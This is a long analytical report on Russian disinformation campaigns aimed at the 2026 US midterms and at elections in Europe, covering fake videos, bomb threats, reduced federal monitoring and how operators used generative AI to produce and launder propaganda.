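The timing alone made false claims about voting likely in the final weeks. A smear against a candidate has less effect as more people vote, but a story about a rigged count can do harm after the polls close, and perhaps more once one side knows it has lost. Storm-1516 had also spread such claims in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. Many Americans were already suspicious. In a Politico poll cited by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, more than a third of Americans thought the 2026 midterms were likely to be "stolen".

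### The fake ballot videos of 2024

In late October 2024, Storm-1516 released a staged video that purported to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying postal ballots marked for Trump. Michigan Public's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024) pointed out on 25 October that the envelopes and ballots in the video differed from the ones the county uses. County officials could easily check this because they had the real materials.

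The makers had also overlooked a Pennsylvania law that bars officials from processing postal ballots before 7 a.m. on election day (Fortune, 2024), so nobody should have been opening them in October.

The X user who had made the fake popular deleted the post and shared other people's posts calling it false. America PAC, the committee Elon Musk set up to support Trump, also denounced it. By 26 October, some of the people best placed to spread the story had rejected it, although it seemed to help their side.

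The fabricated Georgia video followed within a week. In it, a supposed Haitian immigrant says that he came to America six months ago, already has citizenship and is voting for Kamala Harris, according to The Standard's *Fake US election video signals sprawling Russian disinformation ops*. He also claims to be voting in more than one county. Immigrants normally need three to five years as permanent residents to become citizens, so his story was hardly possible. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state who oversees Georgia's elections, called the video "obviously fake" and thought Russian troll farms had probably made it. On 1 November, four days before the vote, federal agencies blamed "Russian influence actors", according to AP's *U.S. intelligence officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia* (2024).

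Other fakes used the FBI's name. PolitiFact (2024) examined a video posted on X on 1 November that falsely claimed the bureau had caught "three linked groups" rigging early voting by mail. The FBI warned the public about two fake election videos, and the BBC reported the warning the next day. One of the fake voter-fraud reports that DFRLab found on 4 and 5 November used a recording, probably made with AI, of the FBI director appearing to speak to WNYC.

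Local officials can do much less to rebut this kind of fake. A county clerk can say that an envelope is the wrong one but cannot know what the FBI director told a radio station. Only the bureau or the station can say with authority that the statement is fake.

An anonymous witness causes a similar problem. Hnatiuk (2024), in *Video of alleged Arizona election 'insider' is Russian-linked fake*, concluded that a post with a supposed whistleblower from Arizona was Russian propaganda and that someone had altered its video with AI. The post had more than 238,000 views by 6 November, the day after the 2024 election. Fact-checkers had no real person to telephone, whereas in the Talarico case they would.

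### Why these claims are hard to answer

A false claim about voting need not favour a candidate. The Bucks County and Georgia fakes both implied that Democrats were cheating, but the claim about three groups rigging postal votes, as PolitiFact quotes it, mentions no party and could alarm voters of either one. According to Medill, among people who distrusted the midterms, Republicans tended to cite voter fraud and Democrats voter suppression. A story about a broken scanner or a closed polling place can therefore reinforce either suspicion, depending on where the polling place is and who tells the story.

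A claim also takes longer to check than to spread. When someone reports that a machine is switching votes, officials have to find the machine, test it and work out what the voter saw. People made such reports during early voting in Sevier County, Tennessee, in 2026. The county's head of elections said that tests had found no equipment errors and blamed sensitive touchscreens, according to *Rumor Control*, a log of election rumours kept by the activist group 50501 Vets. The complaints stopped after the county handed out styluses. Nothing connects that rumour to Russia, but it shows how much work an innocent problem can create.

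Sevier County had days to resolve the complaint. If it had started on election morning, some voters might have gone home before anyone tested a machine, and a correction that evening would have come too late for them.

The Bucks County and Georgia videos were easier to expose because they included details that officials could check. No single county can disprove a vaguer claim, such as that "they" are destroying ballots in "a swing state".

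The last advantage is that the fakes usually build on suspicions Americans already have. Fortune's story about the Bucks County fake quoted an observation that Russian disinformation exploits an existing "groundswell of discussion" about immigrants voting illegally. In July 2026, Trump administration officials added to that discussion by saying they had found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states. Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) reported in *Trump's noncitizen voter data remains a mystery* that those states did not know where the numbers came from. Unlike the 2024 Georgia fake, a new video in the same style would have had an official figure behind it.

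### The bomb threats of 2024

On election day 2024, polling places in Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Arizona received hoax bomb threats. The commentator Crawford (2026) recalls in *The Election Threats Trump Won't Talk About* that the FBI said many appeared to come from Russian email domains. He adds that the threats disproportionately affected Democratic-leaning counties and Black communities.

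These threats are hard to classify as either influence or interference. They did not involve tampering with voter rolls, machines or counts, but a threat that forces a polling place to evacuate can keep people from voting without changing what they believe.

The email domains are also weak evidence of who was responsible. People outside Russia can use Russian email services, and someone who wanted to hide their identity might well choose one. Crawford complains that, nearly two years later, the public has no full account of who sent the threats. The Russian state could have sent them, as could Russians acting on their own or someone with no connection to the country.

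Whoever was responsible, the effect seems to have been limited. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the day's disruptive activity as "minor", according to *Georgia sees record turnout despite bomb threats* (Reinstein and Deliso, 2024).

### From 28 October 2026 to the count

The Russian fakes that MPR News covered on 28 October 2026 were still about candidates. Researchers and fact-checkers do not appear to have publicly attributed any fake about ballots or polling places to Russia from then until late November.

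On the eve of the vote, *Ahead of the Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) listed Russian tactics to watch for, including bomb threats, fake videos of ballot tampering, false announcements that polling stations had closed and invented reports of violence. The list is a forecast, like the one researchers gave NPR. It draws on earlier elections and is not evidence that any of these things happened on 3 November.

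Americans made many false claims of their own. In *After the Vote*, published by the research company Open Measures on 24 November, Jared Holt, who monitored social media for the company, described thousands of accounts sharing reports of power cuts and machine errors on election day. They speculated that someone had caused the problems on purpose to stop Republicans from voting. Many of the problems were probably real and only the motive invented. For instance, equipment trouble in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*).

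On election night, many of the same accounts began calling the vote totals statistically implausible. Holt found that the rumours came from notable accounts and communities that had spread similar stories about earlier elections. The rumours therefore look largely domestic, though foreign accounts could have been among the thousands that shared them.

The federal government's actions also gave people material for false claims. The Justice Department went to court over disputed ballots in California, and a rumour spread that judges had thrown some of them out. 50501 Vets rated this "likely false" on 2 November because no court had set aside any ballots. The administration also sent a record number of federal election monitors and offered a $1 million reward for reports of voter fraud. Holt saw no sign that any of this significantly affected the results.

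Holt saw the fraud rumours "significantly deflate" after Democrats won both chambers of Congress and Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the outcome. The day after the election, an Arizona county official told fellow Republicans that election denialism had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026).

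Trump changed course on 9 November, writing on Truth Social, "Does anybody really believe that this 'Election' was honest" (Executive Watch, 2026, *Trump Revives His Rigged-Election Lies*). Some activists took up such claims, but Holt did not see them spread much further or lead to any action offline. Two days after the post, *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (Klawans, 2026) reported that most Republicans were still not questioning the results.

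The threats to polling places are a separate matter because nobody appears to have said publicly who made them. Bomb threats at Beverley Elementary and other schools around Toledo, Ohio, forced evacuations and delayed voting on election morning, according to KOA's *Bomb Threats Reported At Elementary School Polling Stations In Ohio* (2026). DiMolfetta reported that one polling place in the state briefly moved voting outdoors, probably as part of the same incident. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service were also investigating suspicious letters to election officials. Crawford, who is inclined to see a pattern, says there is no evidence linking those letters to the 2024 bomb threats. The Toledo threats also resemble the 2024 ones, but bomb threats are easy to copy, so the resemblance alone is no reason to blame Russia.

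Certification, when officials make the results final, is harder to judge because some states, including California, do not certify until December, after Open Measures published its review.

### Less activity or less monitoring

The government was watching less closely than in 2024. On election day that year, CISA held public briefings, and when Trump alleged "massive CHEATING" in Philadelphia, a CISA official replied the same day that the agency had "no data or reporting to support these claims", according to Roll Call's *US cyber-defense agency says voting secure nationwide* (2024).

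A year later, much of that system was gone. CISA had run a monitoring room in every election cycle to collect and share information about active threats. It did not open the room for the November 2025 elections, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025). OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025), an AP story, described the agency as largely absent that month. In earlier years, CISA had helped local officials rehearse for events such as a bomb threat on election day or a sudden disinformation campaign.

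The government also stopped funding a service that passes cybersecurity warnings between states. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reported that the service continued with fewer staff, and that officials in Georgia, Minnesota, Washington and New Mexico said they had to pay for it themselves in 2026.

These cuts have a limited effect on the detection of fake videos. The research groups caught the September and October fakes without help from CISA. They had predicted fakes about voting and were looking for them, and fact-checkers were still exposing false videos about candidates in the last week of October. A staged ballot video also has to attract attention to be effective. If one on the scale of the Bucks County fake had circulated on 3 November, one of these groups or a county official would very likely have reported it.

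It is therefore more likely than not that Russian operators put out fewer prominent fakes about voting than in 2024. But Matryoshka's operators post so many clips that a few minor ones about ballots could easily have gone unreported, especially in closed group chats, where researchers see much less.

The operators may also have had little need to invent anything. Thousands of American accounts were already saying that broken scanners were a plot, and Russian accounts could have reposted those claims. That would fit Linvill's description of an operation that attaches itself to stories already in circulation, and it would leave no fake video for fact-checkers to debunk. To find it, someone would have to examine the accounts that spread each rumour, which takes longer than debunking a clip.

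The missing federal effort matters much more for the bomb threats, because outside researchers can study who shares a video on X but can't demand an email provider's records or trace a telephone call. In 2024 the public learned about the Russian domains because the FBI announced them on the day of the threats. Without a similar announcement about Toledo, the lack of a named culprit is almost no evidence for or against Russian involvement.

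## The same methods in earlier US and foreign elections

Darren Linvill told NPR that Russian operators had "run this playbook in half a dozen other countries" across Europe in the previous six months, and that Americans were "just the next in line". NPR published the remark on 23 October, so the six months began in late April. NPR did not list the countries, but readers can check the number against other research. Some of the best-documented campaigns, such as the one in Moldova, took place before that period, but they show which methods the operators had tried before the midterms.

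### Trolls, stolen emails and cartoons

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed people to pose as Americans on social media and argue about politics. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, financed it. Separately, hackers from Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published many of them. Because the emails were real, news organisations spent weeks covering their contents, whereas journalists had nothing comparable to report from the fabricated videos of 2026.

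The 2022 midterm effort was much smaller. *Same Schmitz, Different Day* (Ronzaud, Stubbs and Williams), a Graphika study published five days before that vote, described a campaign aimed at far-right Americans. It relied mainly on political cartoons, which the operators probably made themselves. According to Axios' *Russian-linked disinformation is targeting far-right voters* (2022), the cartoons were racist and inflammatory, and the operators used them in close races for Senate and governor in Pennsylvania, Georgia, New York and Ohio.

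The operators worked on Gab, Parler, Gettr and Truth Social, where they again posed as enraged American voters, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia targets US 2022 midterm elections with information operations*. *Russia reactivates its trolls and bots ahead of the US midterms*, by the reporter Myers, describes a Gab account named "Nora Berka" that resumed posting in August 2022 after a year of silence. It reposted a few conservative messages and then began attacking Joe Biden and other Democrats. The people behind the fabricated Talarico videos also let their account age before using it, but only for a month.

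Graphika connected the cartoons to people involved in the Internet Research Agency's past activity, partly because the accounts had promoted organisations linked to Prigozhin. Jack Stubbs, who co-wrote the study, said the same group had been active in the 2016, 2018 and 2020 elections, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The Texas television station KVIA noted that the analysts did not tie the posts directly to the Russian government. Similar cartoons had earlier drawn considerable engagement from real users, but the 2022 ones had achieved very little by the time Graphika published.

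Nobody has publicly reported a Russian theft and release of emails in the 2026 campaign. This is fairly good evidence that none happened, because stolen emails cannot influence voters until somebody publishes them.

It is less certain that there were no fake American personas maintained for years. Such personas look like ordinary users, and Facebook did not disclose the 2016 troll accounts until September 2017.

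Doppelgänger's personas for the midterms differed from those it used in 2024, when it pretended to be conservative Americans who opposed aid to Ukraine. Alethea found more than 50 accounts, most with Western women's names, that posed as Israelis or French voters and each posted once between 7 and 9 October. An account that posts only once doesn't need a convincing past, and its operator can pose as an Israeli without knowing much about American life.

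One wave of Doppelgänger's posts also resembled the 2022 cartoons, using an AI-generated picture of a Democratic donkey tearing an Israeli flag. The operators posted it on X, however, and none of the published research on the 2026 campaign describes activity like that of 2022 on Gab or similar platforms.

### Moldova and Hungary

Moldova, a former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, elected a parliament on 28 September 2025. President Maia Sandu, who wants the country to join the EU, was not on the ballot, but she founded the governing party. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* traced Matryoshka's smear campaign against her back to at least April 2025. The network also portrayed Moldova as incompatible with the rest of Europe. Moldovans had approved EU membership by a very narrow margin in 2024 (DFRLab, 2026), so a campaign that moved even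 a few votes might have mattered.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group, published several bogus investigations to damage Sandu's credibility. Prigozhin founded the group, which has continued since his death in 2023. A long written investigation is slower to produce than a Matryoshka clip, but sympathetic writers can cite it.

Russia used organisations as well as social media accounts in Moldova. DFRLab described how Evrazia, one of the sanctioned Russian organisations Moscow uses to try to influence elections, later took its Moldovan methods to Armenia. There is no public evidence of anything similar in the midterms. Such an organisation needs local contacts and a way to pay them, which would be hard to hide in a country that prosecutes undeclared foreign agents.

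The Hungarian campaign had more in common with the American one. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), a Clemson report published days before Hungary's April parliamentary election, described an operation aligned with Storm-1516 that spread fabricated stories about the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and his party, Tisza.

The operators used invented media outlets, influencers they had probably paid, and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. Murray and her colleagues considered the marketing accounts a new way of amplifying such stories. These accounts are attractive because an operator can rent them instead of building a bot network.

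Public reports on the Talarico case do not mention marketing accounts, but nobody has publicly said who ran the 15 bots that first shared those false videos or whether they had worked for other customers. Storm-1516's West African actors reportedly lived in St Petersburg, so they may be unrelated to the African links in Hungary.

The evidence that influencers were paid is similar in Hungary and the United States. Murray and colleagues called the Hungarian influencers "likely compensated", and payment in Texas is also inferred from how the accounts behaved. The admission by the man behind AlphaFox in 2024 is better evidence than either.

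### Armenia

After Moldova, Russian operators turned to Armenia, a shift that the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), noted in its annual report in March. Armenia voted for a new parliament on 7 June 2026. Its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had been moving the country away from Russia and towards the EU, much as Sandu had in Moldova. CheckFirst (2026) found that Russian campaigns about Armenia were already trying to spread fear in December 2025, six months before the vote.

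The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, concluded that Russian information operations before Armenia's parliamentary elections aimed mainly to prevent Pashinyan's re-election and promote pro-Russian parties, according to the Odessa Journal's *Armenia faces Russian information operations ahead of Parliamentary elections*. NewsGuard attributed a campaign of false stories about his government to Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to another summary in the Odessa Journal.

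Storm-1516 used many websites in its work on Armenia. CheckFirst's list of the domains it connected to that work takes up about four pages, and a second list covers domains for France. Researchers reported no domains for the fabricated Texas story. The false Ohio and Maine clips used the names of real television stations, so their makers didn't have to invent an outlet and build a site for it.

DFRLab found that Armenian media were resilient against Russian-origin content before the vote, so the country's journalists do not seem to have helped it spread much. The finding does not establish how much of it Armenians saw on social media.

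### Germany and Sweden

In Germany, Matryoshka's operators concentrated on state elections. In a study published in early September, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted 269 of their posts about these elections on X, Bluesky and TikTok. Germany's domestic intelligence service had warned at the start of the year that Russian operations might turn to more local politics. ISD found that the operators recycled stories and formats, made basic production errors and adapted little to local conditions.

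The same network's American clips had a similar weakness. They named Senate candidates from nine states, but the celebrity script attacked the whole party and could have run in any state. The fake newscasts about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson were much more local, which is another reason to think Matryoshka did not make them.

The German and American campaigns overlapped closely enough for Graphika to describe them together in *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, published on 21 September. The report's account of the German campaign begins with a 7 September article by the Foundation to Battle Injustice that accused Chancellor Friedrich Merz, without evidence, of trying to "cleanse the electoral field" before Berlin's state election on 20 September. A pro-Kremlin journalist republished it on another website and on X. Over the next two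 days, fake or repurposed X accounts spread unsupported claims that Merz's party and its coalition partner, the Social Democrats, were manipulating elections.

From 10 to 14 September, other accounts posted the fabricated videos about American Democrats. The operators had therefore started on the midterms while the Berlin campaign was still under way, and they made the same kinds of accusations, of corruption and electoral fraud. Graphika judged with high confidence that Matryoshka and the Foundation to Battle Injustice had produced the material. It did not report any investigation by the foundation into an American candidate, so the foundation's role in the midterm campaign is less clear than its role in the German one.

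Graphika also described the Julia Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker clips as authentic footage with text laid over it. Other accounts of the celebrity campaign mention manipulated or cloned voices, so the network may have used both methods. If Graphika is right about these two clips, they resemble the older Cameo videos against Sandu, which also gave real footage a political meaning the performer had not intended.

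Sweden held a general election in September as well. Nazari and Smirnova report in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that Matryoshka's operators published at least six videos on 18 August against the governing parties, Ukraine and Ukrainian refugees. Only one of the six imitated a Swedish newspaper, Dagens Nyheter. The others imitated German, Polish, French and pan-European outlets, which fits ISD's finding that the operators do little to tailor their work to each country.

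Two days later they released a fake Euronews video claiming that Russian election interference was a myth invented by ruling parties and candidates in Sweden, Germany and France. Within a month, a similar claim appeared in the American campaign, in videos under the names of the BBC, CNN and Politico that falsely accused Democrats of staging "false-flag operations" to blame Russia. The operators also used criticism of their celebrity clips as material for a fake CNN clip, which reported that Roberts, Parker and other actors were suing over the unauthorised use of their likenesses.

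This theme helps the operators because a viewer who has heard that accusations against Russia are a Democratic trick is less likely to believe a fact-checker who says a video is Russian. It also requires almost no knowledge of the target country, since the operators only need to change the name of the party.

### France

Three Russian operations had already targeted France's 2027 presidential campaign. Gabriel Attal, a candidate and the leader of President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance, filed a complaint over online attacks that his lawyers blamed on Russian networks. VIGINUM told AFP that it had linked the operation to Matryoshka with high confidence, The Insider reported.

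Storm-1516 targeted a different politician, Raphaël Glucksmann of the centre left. OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists deepfakes, fake media and manipulated voices among the methods. The fabrications also targeted his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé, and another well-known journalist, Edwy Plenel. In the American cases researchers have described, Storm-1516 used the names of private people to accuse a candidate but did not target the candidate's family.

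Doppelgänger's French personas complained that Macron was spending money on distant wars instead of on struggling people at home. A fake Le Parisien article claimed he had "admitted" that Europe lost its industrial edge because it lost cheap Russian gas. The operation's posts for Americans focused on Israel and barely mentioned Ukraine, but used the same technical system. More than 1,000 accounts inserted the posts into replies to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, without adding any words that a keyword search could find.

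At least one American is involved in the European work. NewsGuard, which reported on Storm-1516's campaign against France and Germany in February, counts John Mark Dougan's activities as part of the operation. Dougan is a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, and the EU sanctioned him in December 2025. When NewsGuard asked him about the campaign, he said he had never heard of "Storm."

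### Half a dozen countries

Storm-1516 alone nearly accounts for Linvill's number. Since late April, researchers have reported its fabrications about Armenia and France. In September, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) added Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, bringing the total to five. Hungary would be the sixth. Linvill co-wrote the report on Hungary, so he may well have counted it even though the report came out about two weeks too early.

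The Baltic campaign fits Linvill's description less well than the others. DFRLab described an attempt to make other countries doubt that the Baltic states could defend themselves and support Ukraine, which smears three governments but is not obviously meant to win an election. Without the Baltic campaign, Matryoshka's campaigns in Germany and Sweden bring the two operations' total to four, or five with Hungary. His laboratory may also know of campaigns it has not written about. "Half a dozen" is fair as a round number, but it probably covers more than one operation or more than elections.

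Graphika's report of 23 October found that the Russian operations active in the midterms had also targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere in 2026, according to NPR's summary. It listed their methods as AI-generated audio and the impersonation of politicians, celebrities and media outlets, all of which were also used in the American campaign.

The operators work on several countries at once, which makes "next in line" less accurate. Matryoshka's operators were working on Germany and the United States in the same week, and Doppelgänger's October posts addressed American, Israeli and French politics. The EEAS counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation worldwide in 2025, with Ukraine the main target, followed by France, Moldova and Germany, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. About 29% of the incidents had a confirmed link to Russia. Storm-1516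 and Matryoshka had also both worked on the 2024 American election.

The foreign cases suggest that the operators do not favor one side of politics, or the opposition over the government. The American evidence could not settle this, because Jim Himes described the Russian campaign as bipartisan but every named American target was a Democrat. In Europe the operators attacked conservatives in Germany and Sweden, a centrist and a Social Democrat's ally in France, and an opposition leader in Hungary whose opponent, Viktor Orbán, was the EU leader friendliest to Moscow. Most of the targets were either firm supporters of Ukraine or a threat to someone who was not, which is close to the explanation Linvill and Himes gave.

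The targets often won. Sandu's party won in Moldova by what Res Publica called a landslide, and Magyar's victory ended Orbán's 16 years in power, according to ThreatCluster. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's foreign election meddling has a losing record. Experts explain why* also mentions victories for pro-Russian forces in Georgia and Bulgaria. John Lough, a foreign policy analyst, told the paper that post-Soviet governments now know the Russian methods well enough to at least reduce their effects. He may be right, but the results alone cannot show it, because a winning party can still lose votes to a smear and a pro-Russian party can win for reasons unrelated to fake videos.

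### What carried over to the midterms

The table covers methods that researchers or officials have described publicly. Operators may have used some of them in more places than it lists.

| Method | Earlier US elections | Elections abroad | 2026 midterms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen emails | 2016 | None in the campaigns above | Left out, as far as is known |
| Fake voters | 2016, 2022 and 2024 | France | Adapted: single-use accounts posing mainly as Israelis |
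| Political cartoons | 2022, on far-right platforms | None in the campaigns above | Adapted: an AI-generated image on X |
| Fake reports under real outlets' logos | 2024 | Germany, Sweden | Carried over, with local TV stations added in Ohio and Maine |
| False accusations with impersonated people | 2024, against Tim Walz | France, against Glucksmann | Carried over, now with an AI likeness of a real former student |
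| Invented news outlets | 2024 | Hungary, Armenia | Left out of the Texas case |
| Paid influencers | 2024, by one man's admission | Hungary, probably | Probably carried over, but without proof of payment |
| Commercial marketing accounts | No public example | Hungary | No public evidence |
| Celebrity videos | No example above | Moldova, before 2025 | Adapted: a common script against all Democrats |
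| Claims that Russian interference is a myth | No example above | Sweden | Carried over, with Democrats as the supposed culprits |
| Bogus investigations by a fake rights group | No example above | Moldova, Germany | No public example about a candidate |
| Sanctioned organisations | No public example | Moldova, Armenia | Left out, as far as is known |

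## What generative AI changed

Most of the methods in the midterm campaign predate the AI tools that the operators now use to carry them out. In October 2026, Storm-1516 told nearly the same invented story about James Talarico as it had about Tim Walz in 2024, this time using an AI-generated likeness of a real former student. Since the story hardly changed, any effect of AI must be on how the operators produce it, such as whom they have to hire and how long a fake takes to make.

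Reporters use "AI-generated" both for entirely artificial clips and for genuine footage with a new soundtrack, so the term is a poor guide to how Russian operations made a given clip.

### What each technique replaces

In a face swap, an actor speaks to a camera, and software replaces the actor's face in every frame with another person's while keeping the actor's expressions and head movements. The operators still need an actor, but not one who looks like the person they are impersonating.

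Voice-cloning software replaces an impersonator by copying someone's voice from a recording and reading out any script in it. Operators who lay a cloned voice over real footage barely have to edit the footage, which suits clips like Matryoshka's fake celebrity messages against the Democrats. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, wrote in its March report that synthetic audio had become a standard part of such videos. It named Storm-1516 and Matryoshka among the operations that had moved from generic AI narrators to cloned voices in 2025.

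With fully generated video, operators need no actor, camera or existing footage, because software creates the pictures from a written description or a photograph. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a case from outside the midterms, in which a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, aimed AI-made videos at audiences in Africa and the UK. OpenAI had exposed the operation a year earlier. This time OpenAI banned a new set of accounts, but found that the operators were also generating videos with other companies' tools, which it could not block.

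Language models do the work of writers and translators. Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts for several platforms, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. The EEAS found that AI-written texts in different languages often followed almost identical templates, which is consistent with operators writing a message once and using software to adapt it.

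### The Texas and Ohio videos

Hany Farid, the Dartmouth deepfake specialist, examined the fabricated videos about Talarico and Sherrod Brown and found that AI had probably generated or altered both, MPR News reported. He called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" and thought AI had likely generated the Talarico one. Darren Linvill described a slightly different method to NPR. He regards face swaps, which need a real person in front of a camera, as a hallmark of Storm-1516.

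The two accounts may not conflict, because people often call a video "generated" when only the face is artificial. But if Farid meant that the whole picture is synthetic, then nobody played the accuser, and Storm-1516 can make such videos without the West African actors it reportedly employs. The published coverage does not settle the question. It omits the measurements behind his judgement, and Lead Stories' label for its screenshot of the video, "AI Student", fits either version.

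Whether the witness in a fake video is an actor or fully generated matters more to investigators than to viewers. The same actor or room may appear in a second fake, which lets researchers connect the two videos. A fully generated witness leaves fewer such clues.

The Ohio clip needed much less AI, apparently little more than a synthetic narrator to read the false accusation against Brown. A human narrator could have done the same job in 2016. AI made the work slightly easier, because an operator in Russia no longer has to find someone who sounds like an American newsreader and will read out a libel.

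### One website before and after

The best evidence on productivity concerns text and comes from a single website. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a site in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The site helped to launder more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Members of Congress repeated one of them, the false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Nearly everything else on the site was filler that made it look like a working newspaper.

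Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied their filler word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They changed little more than the name of the source. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched an article another outlet had published the same day. One article from the first day carried a note crediting "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

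The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before the BBC exposed the site. After the site adopted AI, its daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else in the operation, such as its staff or budget, changed at the same time.

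AI may have raised output because the operators had been short of suitable articles. The increase is hard to explain by time saved, since copying and pasting an article takes very little time and rewriting it adds a step. When the operators copied articles, they depended on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could start from Fox News or Russian state media, translate where necessary and add the slant themselves. Some of their instructions to the model appeared in the published articles, including a request for a "cynical tone" about the American government and NATO.

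Using the model also hid the copying. Before the switch, searching for a sentence from DC Weekly could turn up the original article, but afterwards the same search returned nothing. The model also scored possible source articles for importance. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75, and the researchers presume that the operators published the highest-scoring articles.

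Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site's content became more varied, but their main measure does not quite show that. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score is higher when an article is split more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when the researchers used anywhere from 4 to 48 topics. Because they scored each article separately before averaging, the increase shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. A site that published single-topic articles on a hundred subjects would still score 0. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of variety.

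The articles also shifted towards guns and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel that October, which could explain some of this, but the increase remained after the researchers controlled for articles about Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more such stories, or the model's scoring may have favoured them.

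Wack and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasiveness in the rewritten articles, so the operators seem to have published more without lowering quality. GPT-3 was also far weaker than the models available in 2026. But this evidence covers only one website and one kind of work. There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of videos, which were the main product in the midterms.

Researchers could date the switch so precisely only because the operators were careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of another collection of propaganda articles, relied on similar carelessness, using leaked prompts and repeated wording as evidence that a language model had rewritten press reports. Operators could remove the leaked prompts by reading the articles before posting them, but few who publish about a hundred articles a day are likely to read them all.

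### Counting the fakes

Jim Himes told reporters in October that the Russians were "throwing everything out there", according to NPR. Several counts support his impression that the operations had grown, although they measure different things.

In a May 2026 Bloomberg podcast episode, *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*, the reporter Stephanie Baker explained how she had identified nearly 200 posts and videos with the hallmarks of Storm-1516. According to a machine-written summary of the episode, the volume in the first three months of 2026 was double that of a year earlier. Baker's total is not comparable with the 77 operations that the French service VIGINUM counted up to March 2025, because she counted individual posts and videos, and one false story can produce many of these.

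By 2025, Storm-1516 had become the most prolific and fastest-growing Russian operation in NewsGuard's database of more than 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine, according to two of the company's analysts (Maitland and Lee, 2025). Apostol (2025), who calls the network CopyCop, reports in *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* that it created about 300 fake websites that year, at least 200 of them after March for readers in the United States, France, Canada and Armenia.

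AI probably contributed to the growth in websites, because 300 sites need a great deal of filler and DC Weekly's operators had already found a cheap way to produce it with AI. The evidence is weaker for videos, because their recorded number could also have risen if the operations had more money or staff, or if researchers searched harder for fakes.

The EEAS recorded 540 manipulation incidents in 2025. Operators used AI to produce or distribute material in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 in 2024. The data cover China and unidentified operators as well as Russia, and the EEAS warns that its sample is not representative. Its analysts may also have become better at recognising AI, but the increase is too large for better detection to be the main cause, especially as convincing fakes became easier to make over the same period.

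The report is less clear about quality. It describes AI impersonations as increasingly credible, particularly in the Moldovan election, but also notes that average viewers could easily recognise the AI videos of Storm-1516 and Matryoshka as fake. Those two operations mattered most in the midterms, and the real former student likewise called the Texas video "very bad AI". The EEAS thinks such operators put quantity before quality and want to keep their stories in constant circulation, even without a clear target audience.

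Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reached almost the opposite conclusion. The company, an American security contractor, trained machine-learning models to find fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The accounts halved their posting over the period. The number of active accounts varied between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, without a major increase. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for the pro-Russian accounts, and the median number of languages they used rose from two to six. More of them also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

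If original posts fell by half along with the rest, the number of original posts with images would still have roughly doubled. The operators may therefore have posted less text and more pictures, so anyone who collects fake images would see growth even though the total number of posts fell.

The two studies also looked at different accounts. Two Six left out accounts that share only one story and accounts that post about another country's politics without ever mentioning Russia or Ukraine. The first rule would exclude the account that posted the Talarico videos and the Doppelgänger personas that posted once and stopped. Much of the midterm campaign was therefore outside the study, which is better evidence about the long-lived accounts that repeat Moscow's line on the war.

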